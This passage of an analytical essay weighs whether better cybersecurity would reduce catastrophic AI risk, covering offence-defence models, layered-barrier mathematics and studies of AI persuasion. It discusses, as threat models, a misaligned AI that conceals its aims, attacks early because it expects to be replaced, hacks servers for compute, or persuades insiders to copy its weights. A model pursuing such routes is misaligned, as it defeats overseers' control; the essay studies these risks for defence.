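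The difficulty of an attack depends on its goal, and wrecking a machine is much harder than stealing a file. Slayton's example is Stuxnet, the malware with which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The attackers had to learn how Iran ran the centrifuges, which engineers seldom record on a computer. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and set back the nuclear programme by fewer than three months. Slayton does not find this entirely reassuring, because both sides valued the programme far above what they spent, and a determined attacker may spend as much again. AI could also lower the cost. Lohn notes that it may give attackers knowledge of specialised industrial equipment that most human hackers lack, while defenders, who already know their own equipment, would gain less.

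Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, argues that attackers have been ahead for decades across the internet as a whole because one piece of work can reach many victims. The SolarWinds intrusion affected 18,000 companies, and a flaw in the logging software log4j affected hundreds of millions of devices. Healey objects to judging the whole internet by Stuxnet, which he compares to judging the car industry by Rolls-Royce. Defenders can do well on the four smaller scales he identifies: a single system, one attacker against one defender, the running contest between rival hacking teams, and campaigns between states.

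The routes to catastrophe differ in whether the attacker must beat a particular defender or can choose the weakest. To steal a leading model's weights, an attacker has to get past one rich defender, so Slayton's emphasis on good management applies. A misaligned AI looking for computers to run on could take over whichever were least secure, and would benefit fully from the systemwide advantage that Healey describes. Attacks on infrastructure fall between these cases. A group that wants to black out a chosen city has to defeat particular equipment, but one that wants to do damage anywhere can try hundreds of utilities.

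### What would settle it

Bengio and colleagues leave the question open, saying the balance will depend partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards for deployment. Access is a difficult choice because broad restrictions could deprive defenders of tools for finding flaws and responding to intrusions, while attackers run open-weight models where nobody can monitor them. Quality standards look like an easier choice, since they would remove an obstacle that only defenders face. Withers also thinks the outcome is undecided, but judges that AI had on balance helped defenders up to 2025.

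Counting attacks will not show whether attackers or defenders are gaining more, because a rise may only mean that defenders are noticing more attacks. Detection times can mislead too. Healey notes that in 2016 nearly 70% of breaches took months or longer to detect, and about 25% took days or less. By 2020 those figures had swapped. However, much of the improvement probably came from ransomware, because attackers who use it announce themselves to demand payment. How long spies remain hidden would be a better measure.

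It would be most useful to know whether flaws run out. Buterin is probably right if defenders search the same programs with better and better models and find fewer serious flaws each time, and attackers rarely have one that the defenders missed, while Withers is probably right if each new model keeps finding flaws that earlier ones overlooked. The early evidence in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is encouraging. Companies with access to Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws, and there is no evidence that attackers exploited the extra ones.

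Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that Microsoft expects known but unpatched flaws to pile up for several years. If attackers exploit these flaws faster than defenders patch them, quicker discovery will have done harm. As of September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and Martin reports that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. A more direct test would set equally capable agents to attack and defend a realistic company network, once with the defending agent free to act and once with staff approving its changes. The difference in results would show how much the handicap Chismon describes disadvantages defenders.

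## The case that security leaves the worst risks in place

Some of the people who worry most about AI think the risk of catastrophe would change little even if almost nobody could break into important computers any more. They expect the worst outcomes to come from an AI much more capable than people, which would have other ways to achieve its goals.

### Why good AI may not stop bad AI

Steve Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that in many scenarios trustworthy AI would fail to provide the protection many people hope for against AGIs that have escaped human control. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can.

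One of Byrnes's four reasons is that attacking may be easier than defending. This problem is more serious outside computing, because a software maker can patch millions of machines overnight but nobody can vaccinate millions of people that quickly.

People also may not trust the good AGI enough to let it act. It could help most if it controlled things like power grids or weapons, but its owners could not reliably check whether it was as good as it seemed. Security staff already hesitate to let an AI change a firewall.

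The good AGI may also have fewer resources than a rogue one, partly for legal reasons that Otto Barten and Sammy Martin explain in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025). The owners of a defensive AI are liable for what it does, so it has to obey the law. A rogue AI can spread to any server it can hack, take money from hacked accounts and hire people with it. Barten and Martin allow that the defender may have lawful money, staff, public credibility and the help of the authorities. Better cybersecurity would make a real difference, because so much of the rogue's advantage consists of stolen computers and money.

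Byrnes's remaining reason is that defenders may need to prevent the bad AGI from existing. If one running copy can cause a disaster, the good AGI has to stop other people from building it. Some of those people will believe their project is safe, and a few may want their AI to take over. Barten and Martin point out that a defensive AI would usually need the owner's permission to legally shut down someone else's system. Without permission, perhaps only an AI working for the police could act, and only once the other system had broken a law.

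Secure computers would help with the resources and some kinds of attack, but not with trust or the next project. Byrnes thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are all unlikely to solve the problem. The measures he thinks might work are drastic: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on a friendly AGI that fights bad ones and does not let people correct it, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe. He considers all of these improbable, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use an AGI aggressively, and partly because a small mistake in carrying out such a plan could be disastrous.

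This argument depends heavily on how much damage a bad AGI can do before anyone reacts. If it can end civilisation within weeks of its first run, only prevention helps, and Byrnes is probably right about cybersecurity. If it needs years to gather computers, money and helpers, defenders get many chances to notice it, and secure systems hinder it throughout.

### Ways around a secure computer

Darmani's question on LessWrong, which asked readers to imagine that someone had solved computer security, drew several similar arguments. One person argued that an AI that hacks as well as the rest of humanity combined would get past any defence that people could realistically install everywhere, while an AI below that level probably could not kill everyone without human help anyway. Security would then matter only between these two cases, a range that might be narrow. They added that security could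 even do harm by stopping people with a modest, controllable AI from hacking into a dangerous project to shut it down.

Others doubted that security could ever be completely solved. A proof that a program is correct does not cover the electronics it runs on. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, software reads one part of a memory chip so often that it changes data stored in the neighbouring part.

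Most of the sceptics, though, were thinking of routes that don't require a flaw in a computer. An AI could persuade someone to let it out, or to do its work for it. One respondent passed on the worry that a superintelligence could use its written answers to manipulate readers in ways they would not understand even if someone explained them afterwards. On this view, disconnecting the machine from every network doesn't help if anyone reads its output.

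An AI could also cause a catastrophe with weapons. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's essay, said he saw nuclear weapons as the biggest risk because humanity has already built them and aimed them at itself. Barten and Martin imagine an AI that persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires once and threatens to fire again. Some of this is a security problem, because nobody should be able to copy an unknown program onto such a computer. But an AI that designs a new pathogen and pays a laboratory to make it may never need unauthorized access to a computer.

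The economic route needs even less hacking. In one of Barten and Martin's scenarios, companies and governments adopt an AI because it is useful, and come to depend on it. The AI conceals its aims, gains control over factories and robots through legitimate logins and with its owners' approval, and attacks only when it expects to win. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), also describes systemic risks, which can arise without any single system misbehaving. Power might collect in the hands of whoever controls AI, or people might hand over so many decisions that they lose the ability to make them.

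One of Darmani's respondents drew the more moderate conclusion that far better security would not be enough to contain a misaligned AGI, but that containment would be hopeless without it. That seems right, but it leaves open how easily an AI could use people to get around the barriers. Researchers now have some evidence about that.

### How well AI persuades people

The most direct test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

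The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Of 275 individual human persuaders, none did reliably better than the AI. Debaters who then spent eight hours studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them were still about 4 points behind it.

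The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false.

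A misaligned AI would need people to act, and changing their opinions on policy falls some way short of that. One of the experiments came closer to testing whether an AI could get people to act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased average donations by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. However, giving a few pence to charity is much easier than betraying an employer.

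The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give. This fading matters a great deal to anyone trying to win an election, but much less to an AI that only needs to persuade an employee to copy a file once.

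Covert persuasion looks far weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of the 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument.

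Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power measured in experiments has not appeared in real politics. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent more than $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that two candidates attacked by such ads won anyway, and that foreign campaigns using AI struggled to reach real voters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon also cites an estimate that suggests only a moderate saving: once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter won over, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

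But an AI inside a company already has people's attention. *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave 50 professional analysts a statistical task and an AI agent to help. The task involved four choices, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Analysts who had initially preferred the other option switched in 60% of cases. Afterwards, 52% thought of the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's.

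Anthropic had strengthened the agents' preferences, told them not to distort the data and picked questions on which reasonable people differ. The agents had less influence on the final decision about whether to expand the programme that the analysts were evaluating. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts supported it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI could talk an engineer into something plainly forbidden. It does suggest that an AI could influence many small technical decisions, such as which test to run or which warning to ignore, without anyone feeling persuaded.

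A much more capable AI might also persuade in ways that none of these experiments allow and that nobody can test yet. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such an AI could influence a person's allies and nearly everything that person reads, as well as the person.

The evidence supports the sceptics' claim that an AI could manipulate insiders better than their claim that it could manipulate the public. It also shows that manipulation is an incomplete objection to security, because security has always had to deal with manipulated people. If no single employee can copy the model weights, the AI has to persuade two or three of them at once, and each might report it. One of Darmani's respondents noted that some military laboratories keep their computers off every outside network and search staff for USB sticks on the way out. Those precautions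 work whether an employee has been fooled or bribed.

### Three replies, and what they assume

Defenders of the security proposal can reply, as one of Darmani's respondents did, that the first dangerous AI may be strong in only some skills. Barten and Martin describe a "blitz", in which an AI that is superhuman at hacking but not at long-range strategy attacks early. It might do so because it expects its developers to replace it within months and prefers a poor chance of success to none. It might attack power and financial systems, or try to get someone to make a known pathogen. Such an AI falls in the gap treated as narrow in the LessWrong dilemma.

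This reply assumes that AI is much better at hacking than at other dangerous skills, and that the gap will last long enough to matter. The persuasion experiments somewhat weaken the first assumption, since the same companies' models are already good at both hacking and persuasion. Their skill in biology may be catching up too. The reply is still plausible for skills that require a body or a laboratory.

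Another reply is that security can provide temporary protection. Herd thinks defences of the kind Barten and Martin propose would work against AGI but not against an AI that can plan and invent at a truly superhuman level, so they would give months to years of extra safety. He thinks this could be crucial for getting through the period before something better exists.

The extra time helps only if someone uses it. In one case that Darmani's respondents described, a leading laboratory pauses near a dangerous threshold while thieves try to steal its unfinished system. Anyone who supports better security because they think nobody will slow down cannot count on such a pause. They can still rely on work that continues alongside AI development, such as building up vaccine production or research on alignment. But if AI capabilities advance as fast as that work, or faster, the extra months may leave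 people no safer than before.

The remaining reply, which Buterin relies on and Byrnes denies, is that defenders will have powerful AI as well. This assumes that the defenders' AI does what they want, that it isn't far behind the attacker's, and that people allow it to act. Barten and Martin examine the last condition by asking what legal form a defensive AI would take. A private security company could protect its clients' systems but would have few rights outside them. An AI police force could act only on its own territory, and only after a crime. An army could act abroad at the risk of starting a war, and a secret service would run a similar risk if anyone found out. An AI that ran the state could do more, but people would then have given it the power they feared an AI would take.

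Those limits matter most if a rogue AI can take power without breaking the law, as in the economic scenario, and less if it has to hack, because it would then commit crimes early and repeatedly, giving the police a reason to act. Good security could therefore make the other defences work better by forcing a rogue AI either to attempt break-ins that people notice or to take slower routes.

### A ceiling on the benefit

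Estimating how much of the risk security could remove at most is more useful than arguing about whether it "solves" the problem, as both sides tend to do. For each way a catastrophe might happen, the benefit of better security is the size of the risk, multiplied by the share of it that needs an intrusion and by the share of those intrusions that better security would prevent. The total benefit is the sum of these products.

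All the numbers in this example are invented. Each point is a one-percentage-point chance of catastrophe. Each row covers one kind of final disaster, so a stolen or sabotaged model counts under the disaster it leads to.

| How the catastrophe happens | Risk (points) | Share that needs an intrusion | Points that need an intrusion | Points removed if security stops half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People make a pathogen with AI's help | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
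| People use AI to attack infrastructure | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| A misaligned AI takes over | 5 | 40% | 2 | 1 |
| People gradually lose control through the economy | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 4.5 | 2.25 |

If better security prevents half of the intrusions, total risk falls from 10 points to 7.75. Even perfect security could not bring it below 5.5, because that much of the risk does not involve breaking into anything. Someone who believed these numbers should want better security and should also put substantial effort into other ways of reducing risk.

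Security is unlikely to work equally well against every risk, because a misaligned AI may be a far better hacker than any human group. If security still stops half of the intrusions in the first two rows but only a tenth of those in the third, it removes 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.45 points, and total risk falls only to 8.55. The defence is most doubtful against the largest risk in the table, which is roughly what Byrnes and the LessWrong sceptics have argued.

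Attackers can also switch methods. A terrorist who fails to steal a model may wait a few months and download an open-weight one that is nearly as good. An AI that cannot hack into a data centre may earn money and rent one. If half of the attackers stopped by security cause the catastrophe some other way, the benefit in the table halves, from 2.25 points to about 1.1, and total risk is still almost 9. Barten and Martin similarly argue that layered defences fail if an attacker can win everything through a single domain, such as biology, that the other layers don't cover.

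The column of percentages should record how often the attacker could not have succeeded without an intrusion, rather than how often an intrusion was involved. For example, someone who steals a model a week before the developer publishes its weights could have waited and downloaded it, so that theft should not count. This stricter definition lowers the ceiling on how much risk security can remove, and the ceiling falls further as open-weight models improve.

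The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out the benefit of delay. If security delays an intrusion by two years and people stockpile vaccines in the meantime, it has reduced the risk, even though the intrusion does not count as prevented in the table. Failed attacks can also warn people to take precautions against the routes that need no hacking.

### What experts have estimated

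The surveys that might supply numbers mostly cover other questions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes new precautions. The figure for dangerous capabilities in AI systems was 21.5%, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage was enough to count as a catastrophe.

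These percentages can't go straight into the table. The categories overlap, and the one that includes cyberattacks also includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so a respondent who fears only a pandemic could give the same answer as one who fears only hackers. The dangerous-capabilities category also combines hacking with deception and misalignment.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and deliberate human use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. Infrastructure errors don't require an intruder, so even for these smaller disasters,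 better security could do little about one of the two leading causes.

The same experts gave much lower odds to a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, with a median of 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The published summary does not break those figures down by cause, and hacking may well matter less at that scale. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost all the AI experts asked about their worst fear named an engineered pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. Such an attack would depend on hacking mainly if the pathogen's maker had to steal a model to get AI help.

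Loss of control has the most points of any row in the invented table. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who disagreed about what form loss of control would take and whether anyone would notice it before it mattered. Any estimate of the share of this risk that requires hacking should therefore be a very wide range.

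The better estimates concern attacks carried out entirely by hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) sets out a method that multiplies the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm follows. The method could help estimate what share of intrusions a given defence would stop. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses a similar breakdown for worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. It estimates that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the type of exploit best suited to worms, worms that destroy data would plausibly add billions of dollars a year in damage. These attacks all require an intrusion, so security could in principle prevent them, but billions of dollars a year in damage is well short of a catastrophe.

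## What mathematical models say about attack and defence at scale

How many intrusions better security could prevent depends on what happens when AI makes both attackers and defenders far more productive. Two simple models show why equal gains may not cancel out. In both, defenders do better than one would expect from the list of attackers' advantages, but the models rest on assumptions that many real systems don't meet.

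### How many flaws the attacker has left

Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) starts from a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success based on what the attacker and the defender each invest. Investment could mean money, soldiers or hours of searching, and success could mean land captured, machines disabled or flaws found.

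The function gives two measures of the offence-defence balance. The "ratio-for-success" is the defender's investment divided by the least the attacker must invest to reach a given level of success. If a company spends $10 million on its network and an attacker needs $2 million to get in, the ratio is 5. "Success-from-a-ratio" is how well the attacker does at a given ratio of the two investments, such as equal spending. On both measures, a higher number favours the attacker.

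Earlier scholars often treated the balance between attack and defence as constant, so that if $3 million of attack beats $1 million of defence, $6 million must beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe let the balance change as both sides spend more. They compare defence to building a wall along a border. Invaders can go round a wall that covers only half the border, so the second half adds far more value than the first.

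One model of hacking counts the attacker's zero-days, meaning flaws the attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. On average, the attacker finds 100p flaws. The defender misses a share 1 − p of those, so the attacker has an average of 100p(1 − p) usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker finds | Defender has found these too | Left for the attacker | Chance that at least one is left |
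|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 99 | 98 | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 10% |

Growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws and better tools mostly give the attacker more to use. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds, so further investment favours the defender.

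The published formula, A × (N − D) / N, is a little more general. N is the number of flaws, and A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, in units that each find one flaw on average. With equal effort, it gives the same averages as the table. If the attacker works half as hard as the defender, the averages halve, but the peak still comes when the defender has found half the flaws. The ratio-for-success rises and falls in the same way. An attacker who wants one zero-day needs a ninth of the defender's effort if the defender has found 10 flaws, a 25th if the defender has found 50, and slightly more than the defender's effort if the defender has found 99.

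The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, matters more for a catastrophe because an attacker may need only one flaw. In this model, defenders are safe only when they have found nearly all the flaws. Improving from finding half of them to finding 90% cuts the attacker's stock by almost two thirds, but the attacker is still almost certain to have at least one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that defenders achieve little by looking for flaws, because attackers would rarely have found the same ones. In the model, this is right at the top of the table, where the defender's work removes only one of the attacker's ten flaws, but wrong at the bottom.

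Similar tools would help the defender because both sides would find more of the same flaws. If each side finds 50 flaws and 40 of them are the same, the attacker has 10 that the defender missed, instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe think AI tools may overlap more in what they find than human experts do, so they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, even though their basic model favours the attacker at first.

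### When the flaws do not run out

Defenders catch up in this model because Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. They expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws and do so faster than programmers introduce new ones.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that whether defenders can eliminate all flaws depends on whether the list of flaws keeps growing. The paper studies attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads, but the argument also applies to ordinary software flaws. Suppose defenders have at least a 10% chance of finding each unfixed flaw each month, their fixes work, and later updates don't undo them. If a program starts with 100 flaws and gains no new ones, the chance that any remain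 after t months is at most 100 × 0.9^t, which falls below 1% after 88 months. A program with a million flaws takes only about twice as long. But if the list grows without limit, defenders may eventually fix every particular flaw and still have some flaw open at every moment.

Patches take time to arrive, but Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay. In its model, new flaws keep appearing, the defender takes a random time to discover each one, and a team with limited capacity patches them in order. Attackers who are using a flaw draw in others. In the starting case, attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average before it is patched. The paper then doubles both the speed at which attackers join and the speed at which the defender finds and patches flaws. Patching becomes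 comfortably fast, but attackers now multiply faster than the defender discovers flaws, so the average number of exploits has no upper limit. This happens because a few flaws stay hidden so long and attract so many attackers, not because every flaw causes a disaster.

This result depends heavily on what the researchers held constant. The rate at which attackers join doubles, but the rate at which they finish and leave doesn't change, so their net growth rate almost quadruples, from 0.15 to 0.55. If everything in the model ran twice as fast, including the arrival of new flaws, the average would stay at 34. The average also stays finite in a version where attackers lose interest in a flaw over time. A more reliable lesson is that the slower of discovery and patching sets the limit, so an organisation gains little from finding flaws faster if it can't install patches quickly.

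Defenders may also put less effort into finding flaws than attackers do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. If attackers find 90 of the 100 flaws, they can use all 90 when the defender isn't looking, and 45 when the defender finds half of them.

Some contests have no turning point. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is a warship that shoots down incoming missiles. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, each interceptor works 90% of the time, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles then produce one hit on average, and a hundred produce ten. More spending on both sides only makes things worse for the ship, because there is no limit to the number of missiles it may have to stop. Phishing, which Garfinkel and Dafoe leave for future work, looks more like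 the missiles than the software flaws. If a filter stops 99.9% of malicious emails and attackers send ten times as many, ten times as many get through.

### Weak barriers against millions of attempts

An attacker with a zero-day usually still has to get past several barriers. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) asks how many barriers a defender needs if AI lets attackers make vastly more attempts. Worms and other automated attacks already make huge numbers of attempts, but they repeat the same technique, so at any one target they typically all fail or all succeed. Lohn assumes that AI agents will be inventive enough to make every attempt different.

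Suppose there are n barriers, and each fails against a given attempt with chance p. The chance that all of them fail is p^n, so the chance that at least one holds is 1 − p^n. If there are N attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p^n)^N. The chance of at least one breach is whatever remains:

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

One of Lohn's examples has ten weak barriers that each fail 43% of the time. All ten fail together about once in 4,600 attempts, so five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of causing a breach. If the attacker makes five million attempts, a breach is practically certain. However, each barrier the defender adds cuts the attacker's chance per attempt to 43% of what it was, and 17 more barriers bring the total risk back to about 0.1%. The defender could instead keep ten barriers and strengthen each one until it fails about 11% of the time.

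This is the most encouraging result in either model, because a defender can offset a millionfold increase in attempts with less than a threefold increase in barriers. Seventeen more barriers is still a lot, and Lohn notes that each may slow down work or annoy staff.

Lohn also models barriers that only have to delay an intruder until somebody notices. Here the relative speed of the two sides matters much more than the number of attempts. If the defender takes as long, on average, to notice an intruder at each barrier as the intruder takes to break through it, an intruder gets past 20 barriers unnoticed about once in 500 million attempts. If AI makes the intruder twice as fast and the defender no faster, that rises to once in 22,000, and the defender needs 20 more barriers to restore the original odds. A million times more attempts at the original speed would require only 14 more. This is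 a strong argument for slowing intruders down, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions.

### An attacker who learns

The formula above assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt. Lohn also considers a more dangerous attacker, who keeps trying each barrier until it breaks and never has to break it again. The defender hopes to notice this attacker before the last barrier breaks.

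Lohn's example has 15 barriers, each taking an average of 20 tries to break, with a 5% chance of detection on each try. In his formula, the attacker has to go unnoticed through 19 failed tries at every barrier, or 285 in all. The chance of that is 0.95^285, about 1 in 2.2 million. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is below 5%.

That figure is much too optimistic. Lohn gives every attacker the average number of tries, but under his own assumptions the number is random, and the lucky attackers are the ones who get in. Each try has a 5% chance of breaking the barrier and a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, so an attacker has about a 50% chance of breaking each barrier before being exposed. About one attacker in 33,000 would get through all 15 barriers. Among 100,000 attackers, about three would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one breach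 is about 95%.

The broader conclusion still holds after this correction. Adding six or seven barriers brings the chance of a breach back below 5%, and keeping the original 15 barriers but doubling the detection rate brings it to roughly 1%. Improving detection is probably more practical than adding barriers.

Lohn makes two other assumptions, one favouring defenders and the other attackers. The first is that attackers don't tell each other which barriers they have broken, for fear that defenders are listening. Copies of an AI model working for the same group would have less reason to keep quiet, and each copy could start where the last one stopped. Lohn also ignores that a repair prompted by one attacker often stops others too. If a company changes a stolen password, the old one becomes useless to everyone who had it.

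### A flaw that every barrier shares

The formula for L also assumes that the barriers fail independently. Suppose instead that one attempt in a million exploits a flaw that all the barriers share, perhaps in the operating system they run on or in an administrator's account that can switch them off. (This example is not Lohn's, and its numbers are invented.) With five attempts, the shared flaw adds only a 5-in-a-million chance of a breach. With five million attempts, the chance that at least one exploits it is 1 − 0.999999^5,000,000, or more than 99%, whether the defender has ten barriers, 27 or a thousand.

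A weakness that is negligible against a few human attackers can therefore decide the outcome against millions of AI attempts. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. In discussing the Large Hadron Collider, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) gives such failures as one reason engineers generally cannot establish safety by checking a few independent limits.

Partial overlap between barriers is less serious than a flaw common to all of them, which sets a minimum risk that no number of barriers can reduce. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) models partial overlap with a dependence factor, which raises the chance that a barrier fails once the earlier ones have failed. If the factor is 1.5, a barrier that fails 43% of the time on its own fails 64.5% of the time after the earlier ones have failed. Five attempts against ten barriers then have a 4% chance of success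 instead of 0.1%. Adding barriers can still offset a millionfold increase in attempts, but it takes 32 additional barriers instead of 17.

Attackers can also be too similar to one another, which helps the defender. If five million copies of one AI model all try the same few tricks, they make far fewer than five million independent attempts.

Real barriers have overlapping weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reviewed what engineers had learned from running several versions of the same program side by side. They called claims that such versions fail independently "rarely (if ever) correct", but found that several versions were still much more reliable on average than one.

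Frei (2013), in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, measured how often security products miss the same exploits, for the testing company NSS Labs. Network devices meant to block attacks missed 5.8% of exploits on average. If they failed independently, both devices in a pair would miss about 0.3%, but they missed 0.8%. Products that protect individual computers did much worse in a smaller test with 43 exploits. A single product missed 45.4% on average and a pair missed 26.0%, compared with about 21% if failures were independent. Only 3% of the 606 pairs examined caught every exploit. Frei blames the overlap on vendors relying on the same sources of threat information. The products are old, but that explanation could easily apply to AI tools built on the same few models.

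*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one AI model writes a program, defends it and tests it. A single blind spot may lead the model to introduce a flaw, fail to notice it and never test for it. Attackers and defenders who use similar models tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But if the defender's own tools are similar to each other, they miss the same flaws, which helps an attacker who uses something different. Littlewood and Strigini advise choosing each layer of a defence for its strength against whatever is most likely to get past the others. In principle, layers chosen this way can do better than independent ones.

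### Which systems resemble which model

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model fits best where a program is small and changes little, and its maker can update every copy quickly. A mature encryption library inside a browser that updates itself nearly meets these conditions. A company that uses AI to write large amounts of new code every week is closer to Majumdar and Chavan's growing list. Old hospital equipment poses a different problem. Its stock of flaws may not be growing, but attackers can still use a flaw that the maker has found and nobody has patched.

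Lohn suggests that layered defence suits corporate secrets and critical infrastructure, where defenders can choose among many kinds of barrier. A public website may have only one or two. A developer guarding model weights can combine approval by two people, machines with no outside connection, and searches at the door. A single software flaw is unlikely to defeat all three.

Many ordinary companies have fewer independent barriers than they have security products. If one login service controls access to the firewall, the monitoring and the backups, an intruder who takes over that service can get past all three. A trusted software supplier can be a shared weakness for thousands of companies, as SolarWinds was.

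Companies can reduce some of these risks by sharing warnings. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models attackers who adapt to the defences they meet and can choose among many targets. A defender who has to protect each target separately may end up with almost no protection at any of them. If the benefit of a warning from one target carries over fully to detection at all the others, the attacker no longer gains from having many targets. Bono makes an exception for compromised suppliers, because the compromise spreads to their customers automatically. Shared warnings can help those customers only afterwards, by revealing what the intruder does next.

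Lohn's formula gives the chance of a breach at one target, but an attacker may try many. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of breaking into each of 1,000 companies, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is about 63%. Those odds apply only to an attacker who will settle for any target, such as a misaligned AI looking for spare computers.

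## Finding and repairing software flaws with AI: results so far

In these models, better tools protect people only if defenders find most of the flaws that attackers could find, and repair them quickly. Results from 2025 and 2026 are early evidence on whether AI lets defenders do both.

### From a suspicion to a patch

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until other people confirm and fix it. Confirming it means reproducing the failure, judging how much harm an attacker could do and checking that nobody has already reported it. The maintainers, who are responsible for the program's code, then have to write, test and release a patch, which users have to install.

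AI has sped up discovery the most. Mosk notes that searches that once took a skilled researcher weeks can now cover large programs with little human guidance. Confirming a flaw is also faster when a model can write a working exploit, because the exploit proves that the flaw is real. An AI can draft a patch in minutes, but people still have to decide whether it is correct. Vendors often release patches on a fixed schedule, such as Microsoft's monthly one, and finding flaws faster does not shorten the wait between releases.

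### The AI Cyber Challenge

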